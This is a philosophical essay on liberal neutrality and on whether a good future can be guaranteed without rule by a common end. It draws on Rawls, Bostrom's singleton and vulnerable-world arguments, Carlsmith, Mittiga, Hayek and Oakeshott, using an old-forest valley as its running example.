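# Securing a Good Outcome Without Fixing a Destination: Guarantees, Rule and Liberal Neutrality about Ends

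## What it means to secure a good outcome, and what neutrality about ends means

Liberal neutrality is the view that a state should not take sides between its citizens' ideas of what makes a life worth living. *Justice and human good* notes that some defenders present it as an extension of religious toleration, on which a state that stays out of quarrels between churches should also stay out of quarrels between ways of life. The main rival view, perfectionism, holds that the state may promote good ways of living because they are good. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2022) treats debates over perfectionism as central to contemporary political philosophy. The dispute gets harder when people want to guarantee some good, such as a just society or a flourishing far future, instead of merely pursuing it. If only control over people's choices can guarantee a result, anyone who wants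 the guarantee must also want that control.

Suppose a valley has a hundred acres of old forest, and most of its residents want that forest to be standing in two hundred years. Others have decent reasons to disagree. Some would rather grow wheat on the land to feed families, and a few would log it to pay for a school. Nobody alive now will live that long, so the majority are trying to decide for people whose wishes they cannot know.

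They might try to secure a destination, which is a specific state of the world that people choose in advance. Here it is a hundred acres of old trees, on this ground, two centuries from now. Or they might settle for a direction of improvement, which is a way of telling better from worse with no final state to reach. For the woodland, this could mean that each decade should leave it healthier than it was. The philosopher Karl Popper called the political version of this "piecemeal engineering", which means finding the most urgent problem, fixing it and moving on to the next. The people of a valley could follow a direction faithfully for two hundred years and end up with something nobody had pictured, perhaps healthy young woodland on the far slope and wheat where the old trees stood.

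The residents could instead secure a good starting position by storing seed, keeping the soil healthy, saving money and maintaining a council that makes good decisions. Their descendants could then have a forest if they wanted one, but they could also clear it. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a civilisation about to build superintelligent machines should secure this sort of position. He compares it to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but still know that they should get to higher ground.

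Lastly, the residents could set a limit, such as a ban on felling any tree more than three hundred years old, and leave everything else open. Limits differ from destinations only in degree, by how many different futures they leave open. "Never fewer than a hundred acres of old trees" is worded as a limit, but if the residents enforce it for two centuries, they will arrive at exactly the destination.

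### How sure is sure

A strict guarantee produces a result whatever the people concerned choose. A weaker guarantee holds only while their wants stay roughly the same. If every generation in a valley loves its forest, an ordinary yearly vote may protect it, and nobody will notice that there is no strict guarantee.

Even that may be too hopeful. Clark (2020), in *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice*, imagines a reasonably just society with a hundred acres of forest. The citizens agree, by a very large majority or even unanimously, to clear one acre for a basketball factory. The next year they clear another for a museum, and eventually only fifty acres are left, though no one has suffered an injustice. The losses run one way because a factory tends to stay once it is built, while a decision to preserve an acre is challenged repeatedly. Clark adds a psychological cause. People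 who grow up with fifty acres treat fifty as normal, and they mind further losses far more than they would value regaining what was cleared. This is a thought experiment, and abandoned farmland does sometimes return to trees. But old forest takes centuries to replace, so the one-way pattern is a fair assumption for the valley.

The usual example of an arrangement that guarantees its result comes from John Rawls, the American philosopher whose work set the terms of most of this debate. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) describes several people who ought to divide a cake equally. One of them cuts it and takes the last piece. Since he wants as much cake as he can get, he cuts equal slices. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because the standard for the right result is independent of the procedure and prior to it, and the procedure is sure to reach that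 result. Even here, the guarantee depends on what the cutter wants. If he is not hungry, or would like a friend to have more, he may cut uneven slices. Rawls thought perfect procedural justice rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice because it has an independent standard, to convict the guilty and nobody else, but no procedure is certain to meet it. Fair gambling has no independent standard, so whatever distribution of cash a series of fair bets produces is fair. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice. Whether the valley's yearly vote is more like the trial or the gambling depends on what the residents think the vote is for. If it is meant to save the forest, it is an unreliable tool, but if it is meant to let the valley decide, clearing the forest is as proper an outcome as keeping it.

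### Why the residents disagree

The residents hold different conceptions of the good, or views of what makes a life or a world worth having. One wants to live among trees older than any family in the valley, and another wants a farm to pass on. For Rawls, a person's good consists in successfully carrying out a rational plan of life, and he declines to rank these plans against each other as long as they are compatible with justice. He compares people's positions by their primary goods, which are things a rational person wants whatever else they want: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. A forest is not a primary good, because someone who plans to grow wheat has no use for it. Clark concludes that, on Rawls's account, the forest's survival is not itself a matter of justice and depends on what citizens will vote to pay for.

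Two claims about such disagreement have confusingly similar names. Value pluralism is the claim that there are many real goods, that they conflict, and that no single scale ranks them all. On this view, a beautiful forest and a full granary are both worth having, but no common measure tells us how much of one is worth how much of the other. The claim is about goods, not people's opinions of them, and it does not entail relativism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* points out. A value pluralist can consistently say that a valley full of toxic waste is simply worse than either.

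Reasonable pluralism is the claim that free and reasonable people will go on disagreeing about the good. Rawls, in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), counts this disagreement as a basic feature of democracy. It arises from what he calls the burdens of judgment, the ordinary difficulties of weighing different kinds of evidence and value, which can lead two careful people to different conclusions. For example, two residents can read the same soil survey, argue in good faith for years, and still disagree about the trees.

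Philosophers disagree about how value pluralism and reasonable pluralism are related. Johannsen, in *Species of Pluralism in Political Philosophy* (2021), reports that George Crowder once took value pluralism to imply reasonable pluralism, while Charles Larmore grants only that it may help to explain it. Reasonable pluralism does not imply value pluralism, because someone who thinks pleasure is the only good can still expect honest people to argue about that forever.

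The difference matters because the case for neutrality rests much more on disagreement between people than on conflict between goods. According to Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, reasonable persons think it unreasonable to use political power to repress reasonable doctrines that differ from their own. Larmore (2009), in *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, identifies an underlying idea that he regards as distinctively modern: political principles are coercive, so they should be justifiable to everyone they bind. The farmer who may not plough is entitled to a reason that he could accept as a farmer. Value pluralism alone does not give him that entitlement. Arneson, in *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, calls it a mistake to treat the incommensurability of goods as a reason for toleration, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political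 Philosophy* cites Joseph Raz as a philosopher who accepts value pluralism but rejects state neutrality.

### Neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect

Rawls distinguishes three kinds of neutrality. Neutrality of procedure means justifying decisions without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as impartiality, consistency across cases and an equal chance for each side to present its argument. Neutrality of aim means that the state does not act in order to favour one conception of the good over another. Neutrality of effect means that the state's acts leave every conception of the good equally easy to pursue, so the state would have to offset a policy that happened to help one way of life.

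Liberals mostly give up on neutrality of effect, because almost nothing a state does would meet that standard. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, points out that it is harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to flourish under the basic liberties than under a system that locks people into them. A fair distribution of wealth makes things harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals do not think they owe anyone compensation for either, and Patten infers that they recognise no general duty of neutral effects. In the valley, the council could not meet such a duty. If it keeps the forest, the farmers lose; if it clears the forest, the others lose; and if it divides the land, anyone who cares about the forest as a whole loses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of neutrality generally mention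 neutral effects only to set them aside, though Steven Wall has argued that they do so too quickly.

That leaves procedure and aim, and most defenders of neutrality rely on one or both. They tend to interpret neutrality of procedure more loosely than Rawls did, as a requirement that the state not justify what it does by a disputed judgment about the good life. The appeal of this version is partly practical, since officials' aims are often hidden or mixed while the reasons they give are public. Rawls claimed only neutrality of aim for his own theory, which rests on substantive moral values and so fails his strict test of procedure, though it meets the looser requirement. *Neutrality* (2014), an entry in the Cambridge Rawls Lexicon, attributes this to the veil of ignorance, the device by which Rawls has imaginary parties choose principles of justice without knowing their own conceptions of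 a good life, so that they cannot favour those conceptions.

Both tests may be too easy to pass. Patten imagines legislators who take no view on whether the majority's religion is true but establish its church to make the state look more legitimate. Their aim and justification are both neutral, yet the state plainly prefers one religion. Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally, whatever the motive or result. A council that opens a playing field to any team meets that standard even if nearly everybody wants softball and the few cricketers can never form a team. Patten thinks the state has a strong reason to be neutral in this way, but that other considerations can sometimes override it.

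The valley example can parallel the church example. Suppose the council protects the hundred acres because the roots hold up the hillside above the houses. Farmers and loggers live in those houses too, so they share this reason, and neither the aim nor the justification favours the forest-lovers. The fence and the fines would be the same if the council had acted out of reverence for old trees. A neutral state can therefore hold people to a quite specific result, provided its reason is one they share.

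Clark goes further and argues that neutrality itself can require preservation. Some ways of life go out of fashion but can still be revived. A person who wants to live as a samurai today will have little company, but can still have a sword made and learn to use it. Birdwatching is different, because nobody can take it up again once the birds and their habitat are gone. A generation that destroys what a way of life physically needs decides in advance which lives its successors can lead, which neutrality was meant to prevent. The argument is persuasive, but how much it protects depends on how narrowly one describes a way of life, and Clark leaves that open. A way of life described as "being outdoors" hardly depends on any particular forest, while one bound up with an ancestral place depends on the forest that grows there. Neutrality therefore gives the valley a reason to keep some old woodland,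 but a reason to keep this particular woodland only if somebody's way of life depends on it.

### The argument

With these terms defined, we can state the worry about certainty and control as a step-by-step argument. The argument is a reconstruction and does not quote any one author.

1. Whatever reliably produces a specific result must prevent departures from that result or correct them.
2. So the mechanism must contain a specification of the result somewhere.
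3. To prevent people's departures from a chosen result is to rule them by that end.
4. So a guaranteed good is a form of rule, and a neutral institution cannot give one.

In the valley, the mechanism might be a warden who has a map of the hundred acres that must stay wooded and stops anyone who starts to clear them. The cake has no warden, but somebody decided that the slices should be equal and picked a rule to make them so. A formal model can settle whether steps 1 and 2 hold in every case, including cases where no official consults a map.

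Step 3 relies on the idea of rule by an end, which means directing or stopping people because their choices would lead away from a chosen result. A warden who stops a man from ploughing his own field, because trees are planned there, is ruling him by an end. A warden who stops the man from ploughing up his neighbour's field also uses force, but he does it to protect the neighbour's right, and would do so whatever the valley was going to look like in two hundred years.

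Step 4 is too strong. A neutral institution can sometimes enforce a specific result, as in the hillside case, where everyone has reason to want the houses to stay where they are. The step is more plausible when the residents disagree about whether the result is good at all and the council's only reason for imposing it is that one side is right about the good life. Both conditions hold for a forest loved for its own sake and for most visions of an ideal society.

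There are four positions on the argument. Some people accept both the argument and the rule that comes with it, because they think the good at stake is worth having a ruler. Others accept the argument but give up the guarantee, preferring an order held together by common rules (a nomocracy) to one held together by a common purpose (a teleocracy), even if the forest may then be lost. Moderate perfectionists deny step 3, since a state can support the forest with grants and schooling and leave everyone free to ignore it. Mang, in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, holds that paying for such measures out of taxes involves only an indirect and justifiable form of coercion. The fourth position is to secure something less specific than a destination, such as sound soil, a full seed bank and a council able to change its mind, so that far fewer of the residents' choices count as departures.

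## The case for aiming at the good and securing it by power

Some people accept that guaranteeing a good outcome requires a ruler, and would rather have the ruler than lose the outcome. They think unchecked competition will slowly destroy most of what anyone values. On this view, a society that refused a ruler would still lose its old forests, its music and its leisure, even though nobody chose to give them up. The writers who argue this most carefully do not sound pleased about it, and they give some of the best reasons to fear such a ruler.

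### How competition wears values away

Suppose a second valley lies over the hill from the first, with an old forest of its own. One year its council fells the trees, sells the timber and buys better ploughs. Ten years later it grows twice as much wheat, and its families have started buying farms in the first valley. The first valley can keep its forest and lose its land one farm at a time, or it can fell the forest and catch up. If it catches up, the two valleys are level again but neither has a forest, and this can happen without anyone in either valley wanting it.

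The general argument goes like this:

1. Several parties compete for something scarce, and whoever wins one round is stronger in the next.
2. From time to time, a party finds that it can gain strength by giving up something else it values.
3. Parties that make this trade grow, and the others either copy them or shrink.
4. Once every survivor has made the trade, nobody is ahead any more, but what they gave up is gone.
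5. New inventions keep offering new trades, so in the long run competition removes whatever does not help its owner to win.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this to the distant future in his essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. Music, humour and play may have helped our ancestors win mates and allies, but nothing ensures that they will help our descendants. If minds could run on computers and copy themselves, the ones that did nothing but work might multiply fastest. They might not even be conscious, if consciousness used resources and they could work without it.

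The blogger Scott Alexander gave the argument its best-known form in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In the old stories, people sacrificed their children to the god Moloch in return for victory. Alexander uses the name for any competition that rewards people for sacrificing what they love. He imagines rats that arrive on an island with plenty of food, lounge about and make art. They breed until the island is full. Then one sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

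Since human beings still have art, something must be holding the process back. Alexander suggests four things: we are living through a period of unusual plenty; bodies have limits, so a slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them; firms and politicians have to please customers and voters; and people coordinate through laws, customs and the threat of shunning cheats. He expects technology to weaken the first three. A coffee plantation, for example, has to treat its pickers tolerably as long as they can leave, and has to sell decent coffee as long as drinkers can tell the difference. A robot that picks coffee removes the need to treat pickers tolerably, and a pesticide that raises yields but secretly makes drinkers ill lets the plantation sell worse coffee without losing customers.

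*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and that niceness can win if we make them only 95 per cent selfish. This works well for traps in which most people would cooperate if they expected others to, because a little goodwill can get cooperation started. It works less well for the rats, because a generous sect still loses ground to a ruthless one that breeds faster, even if the average rat is kind. A better objection is that step 3 requires very tight competition. Many countries, firms and families face weak enough competition that they can keep something useless they love, and they do so for generations. The argument is therefore much more convincing about the very long run than about the next fifty years.

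Alexander thinks that if coordination is the only brake left, it is not enough for one country to coordinate well. A country could ban dangerous research and subordinate its markets to human needs, but its neighbours would still compete with it through trade, ideas and armies. It would have to join the race, lose it, or spend more and more of its wealth on keeping everyone else out. He concludes that the only lasting answer is what he calls a Gardener, an agent powerful enough to suppress all competition everywhere and committed to human values.

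Alexander has a superintelligent machine in mind for the job. He also considers monarchy, on the theory that a king has already won every competition and can attend to the common good, but he points out that the country then depends on one man's whims. Real kings also face competition, since they have to keep their generals and tax collectors loyal. Alexander calls the choice between tyranny and failed coordination a really hard problem, and gives Stalin as an example of how control can go wrong.

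### A single power at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives a more general term for such a power: a singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the main features of its territory, including taxation and the division of land. A world dictatorship would be a singleton if it had no rivals within reach, and so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine.

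All of these could solve global coordination problems. A singleton could end arms races, which are expensive even without a war. It could also stop rival groups from racing to colonise space. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, such a race would use up much of what the groups were competing for. A singleton could also deliberately change which traits help a population to survive and multiply. On the rats' island, this might mean limiting family size so that a sect of artists would not be outcompeted. Bostrom sees no firm reason to think that evolution always leads to good outcomes, so someone who wants it to go well may have to alter its incentives.

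The main danger is that the singleton turns out bad. When an ordinary state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, some of its people can leave, and those who stay can see that life is better elsewhere. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its people or show them a better life. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies as a precaution. He also thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind control let it prevent every internal challenge. That would be an extreme case of lock-in, an event after which nobody can change a set of values or institutions. Even so, he thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton.

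### Races that agreement can stop, and races that it cannot

In a July 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people tend to treat two problems as one here, and that Alexander's essay does not separate them clearly enough.

One is a race that leaves all the participants worse off than some available alternative. Two countries build huge arsenals because each fears the other, though both would rather have small ones and save the money. In principle, they could avoid this with an agreement that each trusts the other to keep. Such an agreement may be very hard to reach, but neither country wants the race, and better technology may make coordination easier. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such races. If he is right, they call for treaties and inspectors, but perhaps not a ruler.

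The other problem would remain even if everybody were excellent at making agreements. It concerns what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy their rivals' strategies. Suppose a person trying to fill the universe with happiness is competing with a machine trying to fill it with paperclips. Both need resources first and can gather them in the same way. They differ only in what they do with the resources at the end, so the person should do about as well as the machine.

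Carlsmith's main counterexample is a kind of agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning an entire galaxy would let an agent reach the next one 1 per cent faster, a locust would burn it at once, while the paperclip machine would refuse because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. Anyone who wants to do something with galaxies cannot copy the locust's strategy without destroying what they were competing for. They also cannot negotiate a treaty with the locust against burning galaxies, as they could with the paperclip machine, because the locust wants to burn them.

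Good values might also be a disadvantage in more ordinary ways, because an agent without them can move faster. An agent with good values may refuse to lie or steal to win, or may have fragile human beings to protect. It may also lose time considering whether its plan would cause suffering, or making sure that its successors will share its values.

How much this matters is uncertain. Carlsmith admits that it is a little like cheating to pick, out of all possible values, the ones most likely to beat his own. The locust case also depends on whether burning a galaxy gives locusts any real advantage, and on whether space favours attackers over defenders. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80 per cent, and inferred that ignoring locusts would lose perhaps a fifth of the future's value. That is only a guess, but a fifth would still be a great loss.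 Carlsmith adds that a world of locusts might not be entirely bleak. They would need intelligence to build spaceships and fight wars, and if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, they would be conscious.

He still concludes that the best futures would require constraining competition a good deal, at least competition from locust-like values. This might mean forbidding anyone to create agents with such values, or limiting space colonisation, reproduction, technology or military power. He assumes that a good future needs some powerful agents who are trying to bring it about, an assumption that is more plausible if the best futures are a narrow target. He compares the remedy to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

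He warns that people who call for more control usually picture their favourite version of it and may get another. That version could be totalitarian, or merely incompetent and stagnant, like a guild that keeps newcomers out of a trade, with the same culture everywhere and an end to experiment and discovery. He adds that control might not even work, because competition goes on inside institutions as well as between them, and a power trying to stop all of it would need extraordinary foresight. If it froze everything in place to be safe, people could no longer learn or grow.

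Someone in the audience suggested a lighter solution, forbidding locusts and letting everyone else live as they like. In the terms used for the valley, that is a limit. It resembles stopping a man from ploughing up his neighbour's field, since the locusts would take what everybody else needs. Carlsmith agreed that the problem gets easier if only a narrow range of values causes it, but he thought one would still have to check all the other ways good values might lose.

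Another questioner pointed out that the first locusts will probably be only partly locust-like. A company that has come to value growth for its own sake already fits that description, as does an expanding empire. Carlsmith answered that the same case for constraint applies at every degree. But then somebody has to decide how much ambition is too much, and the stricter they are, the more ordinary lives they will be directing.

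### When survival is at stake

The case for a strong power relies on much less theory about values if the alternative is mass death. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far we have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make one.

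Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people find a very different way of governing the world. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion, would commit mass destruction if it were easy, and that no punishment would deter them.

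Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when it matters most, and policing that can stop an attack while someone is still preparing it. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device that everybody wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Bostrom also worries that such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to react. One answer is to build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, which he acknowledges would be "turnkey totalitarianism".

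Bostrom stops short of proposing this as a plan. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no verdict on whether surveillance and world government would be desirable overall, and he says he is leaving out most of the case against them because people already know it. He does mention that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government committed to a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. In practice, he thinks it might be prudent to start with smaller measures, such as closer oversight of biology laboratories.

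Bostrom's argument also supports policing for only a narrow purpose, which is to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. Hardly anybody's conception of the good requires destroying a city, so a state that prevents it is not taking sides between ordinary ways of life. But a camera around someone's neck records everything else as well, and a government could use the same system to enforce a religion or protect a forest. Bostrom also notes that his hypothesis does not require the power at the top to be legitimate. A single superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough.

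*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we may not have to assume technology will keep advancing. The first reply is weak if one person is enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is more promising, but Bostrom considers abandoning dangerous research and thinks it too limited to be a general solution. Stopping research everywhere would also require something close to a singleton.

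In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to the thinking behind such proposals. They argue that a small group with unusual moral views has dominated the study of existential risk (threats of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects), and that many more people should have a say. They say Bostrom's article argues that extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing are needed. Critics said that this misrepresents him. Defenders of the paper replied by quoting his closing advice that fundamental changes in policing and global governance may be the only way to stabilise civilisation, and said that he had made turnkey totalitarianism the centrepiece of public interviews. A reader made a similar complaint about another forum essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, insisting that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single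 misuse of biotechnology could kill billions.

Bostrom's text partly supports each side. He never recommends building the system. But the reader's version is too narrow, because he also says that surveillance and global governance would protect against a wide range of dangers, and that this is a considerable reason to bring them about. Cremer and Kemp's broader point holds on either reading. Somebody would have to decide how much risk of tyranny to accept in exchange for less risk of catastrophe, and it matters a good deal who decides.

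### Emergency and legitimacy

Climate change is a slower emergency, and it has produced a more direct argument about the right to rule. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, the political theorist Ross Mittiga (2021) asks when authoritarian power could be legitimate. He calls power authoritarian when it restricts rights, bypasses democracy and concentrates in the executive. He distinguishes two parts of legitimacy: a government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future, and contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways they can accept. Today most people take acceptable use to mean respecting democracy and individual rights, but in earlier times people cared more about a ruler's religion or ancestry.

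Governments can usually keep people safe while respecting democratic procedures and individual rights, but when an emergency forces a choice, Mittiga thinks safety comes first. He regards it as legitimate that even firmly democratic states restricted movement and gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. If climate change threatens people's safety more gravely, and democratic procedures or individual rights prevent governments from dealing with it, then legitimacy may permit or even require suspending those procedures or rights. As examples of such obstruction, he cites Washington State voters' rejection of a carbon tax and a twelve-year campaign to repeal a modest reform of US lightbulb standards. He does not think climate policy could excuse a regime guilty of horrifying abuses, and he offers the argument as a warning that people who dislike authoritarian government should act early, before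 an emergency arises that only such a government could handle.

Mittiga sets aside whether authoritarian governments do better on climate, and most of the replies start with that question. *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* finds that autocracies' climate efforts vary with how fossil-fuel wealth combines with constraints on the ruler. *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?* (2024) points out that authoritarian countries produce a growing share of the world's carbon emissions. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), in the *Journal of Democracy*, agrees with the scholars Lazar and Wallace that authoritarianism is not the answer, but doubts that regime type is the main constraint, since interests that profit from carbon can capture policy in democracies and autocracies alike.

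Mittiga's argument is conditional, and these findings remove much of the reason to think its condition holds, though they do not refute the argument itself. A ruler who can override everyone's objections to cut emissions can also override them to raise emissions. ZNetwork's *Eco Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy* goes further, using Mittiga's own terms to argue that Western states have failed on climate because they are not democratic enough. That claim is harder to reconcile with Washington's carbon tax, which voters rejected.

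The length of the emergency is also a problem. Wars and pandemics usually end, and people can then demand their rights back, but climate change may last for generations. Mittiga himself expects it to permanently change which uses of power people consider acceptable. After a century, emergency rule would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary authoritarian constitution.

### One supreme power and many ends

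Bostrom explicitly allows that the ruling power, or singleton, need not be a dictator with a plan. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its policy. A superintelligent machine in charge might only maintain security and a few other background conditions, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it from day to day. There might not even be a ruler in the usual sense. Bostrom counts a moral code as a possible singleton if its followers favour one another so strongly that everyone else finds it worthwhile to join, and if it then coordinates what they do.

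So a supreme power need not impose a single end. A world republic could forbid private armies and locusts and let each valley decide about its own forest. This makes the first position much more attractive than it looked when the only candidates for supreme power were a king and a Gardener.

The competition argument gives us a reason to want some power able to hold a good future in place, but that power may not use its ability, so having it does not secure the good outcome. The citizens of the world republic might come to value growth above everything else and vote to lift every restriction. If they are free to do so, the good future lasts only while their wants stay roughly the same, which is the weaker kind of guarantee. If the constitution forbids it and the republic enforces the constitution against them, the guarantee is stricter, but the republic is then ruling them by an end on that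 one matter.

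## The case for common rules without a common end

Many liberals would let the citizens of that republic vote as they please. They would rather lose a good future than have a government force it on people. They think common rules can hold a free society together without a common goal. In a valley governed this way, each family does what it likes with its own land, within the law, and no official has a plan for how the valley should look in two hundred years.

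People hold this view for different reasons. Some think nobody knows enough to choose a destination well and steer a whole society towards it. Others think that even a planner who did know enough would have no right to enlist people who disagree with him.

### What nobody in office can know

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek did most to develop the argument from knowledge. Hayek (1968), in *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought*, borrowed two Greek words for order. A taxis is an arrangement made for a purpose, such as a firm or a government department. A cosmos is an order that forms without anybody designing it, as people who follow certain rules adjust to one another. His main example is a market.

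The rules differ too. A hospital's rules set how often the night nurse checks the ward, and they make sense only because the hospital exists to treat the sick. The rules behind a market, such as those against theft and fraud, apply to everybody in an unknown number of future cases, whatever their aims. Hayek calls such rules end-independent. Nearly all of them are prohibitions. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek (1982) found only a few that impose a duty on someone who has done nothing to incur it, such as some duties within families and, in English common law, the duty to help people in danger on the high seas. The prohibitions mark out a domain for each person and leave him to decide what to do with it.

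A society that limits compulsion to rules like these is a nomocracy, and its public good consists only in preserving the order that the rules make possible. A society in which everyone must serve the same ranking of ends is a teleocracy. Hayek prefers a nomocracy largely because it can use more knowledge. The organiser of a taxis can plan only with the facts that reach him, whereas people in a cosmos can act on what they know without reporting it to anyone. Hayek gives the example of a manufacturer who can use either aluminium or magnesium. If aluminium becomes cheaper relative to magnesium, he switches to it, which leaves more magnesium for other people. He needs to know only the relative price, not whether somebody has opened a mine or closed a factory.

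People can also help each other in this way without sharing any aims. A devout farmer sells wheat to a baker, who sells bread to an atheist printer, and all three are better off. They have to agree on rules about theft and contracts, but not on whether God exists. The members of an organisation, by contrast, must either agree on its ends or submit to somebody else's.

In exchange, everyone has to give up control over the details. Hayek compares society to iron filings on a sheet of paper with a magnet underneath. We can predict the general shape of the chains the filings will form, but not the position of each chain, which depends on the weight and roughness of every filing and on small bumps in the paper. Someone who knows a society's rules can foresee only the general character of the resulting order. The details depend on facts scattered among millions of people, and an official who fixes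 the details by command overrides the decisions that made use of those facts. This remains true even if somebody designed the rules. Some rules would produce no order at all, such as a rule that everyone must kill or flee from every stranger.

A valley council that followed Hayek could not promise anyone a hundred acres of old trees, but the people who love the forest could pool their money and buy it. Hayek (1971) argues in *Principles or Expediency?* that freedom means each person can use his own knowledge for his own purposes, and that this matters as much to an altruist as to an egoist. He also lets government raise taxes and provide services that the market supplies badly, so the council might even buy the forest. But he rules out making the farmers' land serve the forest-lovers' plan. The forest would still have no strict guarantee, since a later council could sell it and a private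 trust could run out of money.

The argument from knowledge is much stronger against some destinations than others. Running a whole economy to a plan requires a vast number of facts, but keeping a hundred acres wooded requires little more than a map and a warden. Hayek himself says that a taxis works better when known resources serve a single ranking of ends. He replies in the 1971 essay that we hardly ever see what we lose through a restriction. A fence around the forest visibly saves trees, but it may also prevent somebody from growing a crop that nobody has thought of yet. If the council considers each fence separately, it will keep overrating them, and the valley will gradually lose its freedom. Hayek concludes that a successful defence of freedom must be dogmatic.

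This explains why councils may underestimate the harm restrictions do, but it does not show that the harm always outweighs the benefits. Unforeseen actions can also be disastrous. Bostrom's black ball, the invention that destroys its inventors, could come from someone using his own knowledge for his own purposes. Hayek's advice is safest where people can notice a mistake and undo it, and nobody can regrow an old forest within a lifetime. Hayek is better known for warning that planning leads towards dictatorship, but his argument from knowledge does not depend on that prediction.

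### Hedges and destinations

Hayek credited the words nomocracy and teleocracy to Michael Oakeshott, a political philosopher at the London School of Economics. He added in a footnote that, as far as he knew, Oakeshott had used them only in his oral teaching. Hayek matched them to cosmos and taxis, terms he had himself borrowed from Greek. The underlying contrast was already familiar in Oakeshott's work. According to Pollux's *Morality and politics in modern Europe*, a catalogue entry for Oakeshott's 1958 Harvard lectures, he set out two opposed understandings of the office of government. On one, government makes and enforces rules so that individuals can pursue their own projects in peace.

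Oakeshott's best-known terms, civil association and enterprise association, come from *On Human Conduct* (1975). Hayek admitted in the preface to his final volume that he had not fully absorbed that book, so his theory owes little to it.

An enterprise association is a group of people who pursue a common purpose, such as a firm, a charity or a football team. People in a civil association share only their recognition of the same laws, and those laws do not exist to achieve anything in particular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016), such laws constrain citizens as Hobbes said hedges constrain travellers. They keep people on the roads without determining where they go.

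Oakeshott did not object to enterprises as such. A football player who stops caring about the game can leave the team, but a citizen often cannot leave his state, or can do so only if its managers allow it. If the state is an enterprise, he must work for a purpose that other people chose. This is very close to rule by an end, and it explains why Oakeshott thought the same purpose could be harmless in a club and oppressive in a state. The residents who love the forest may found a society to look after it, but they may not make everyone in the valley a member.

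Hayek and Oakeshott defend end-independent rules for different reasons, although an essay in VoegelinView reports that Boyd and Morrison (2007) took them to be saying essentially the same thing. Hayek defends such rules because they improve the chances that anyone picked at random will achieve his aims. For Oakeshott, a law's authority does not depend on its usefulness. Proof that a computer could plan an economy better than a market would therefore undermine much of Hayek's case but none of Oakeshott's. Oakeshott had also remarked in 1947 that Hayek's plan to resist all planning belonged to the same style of politics as planning.

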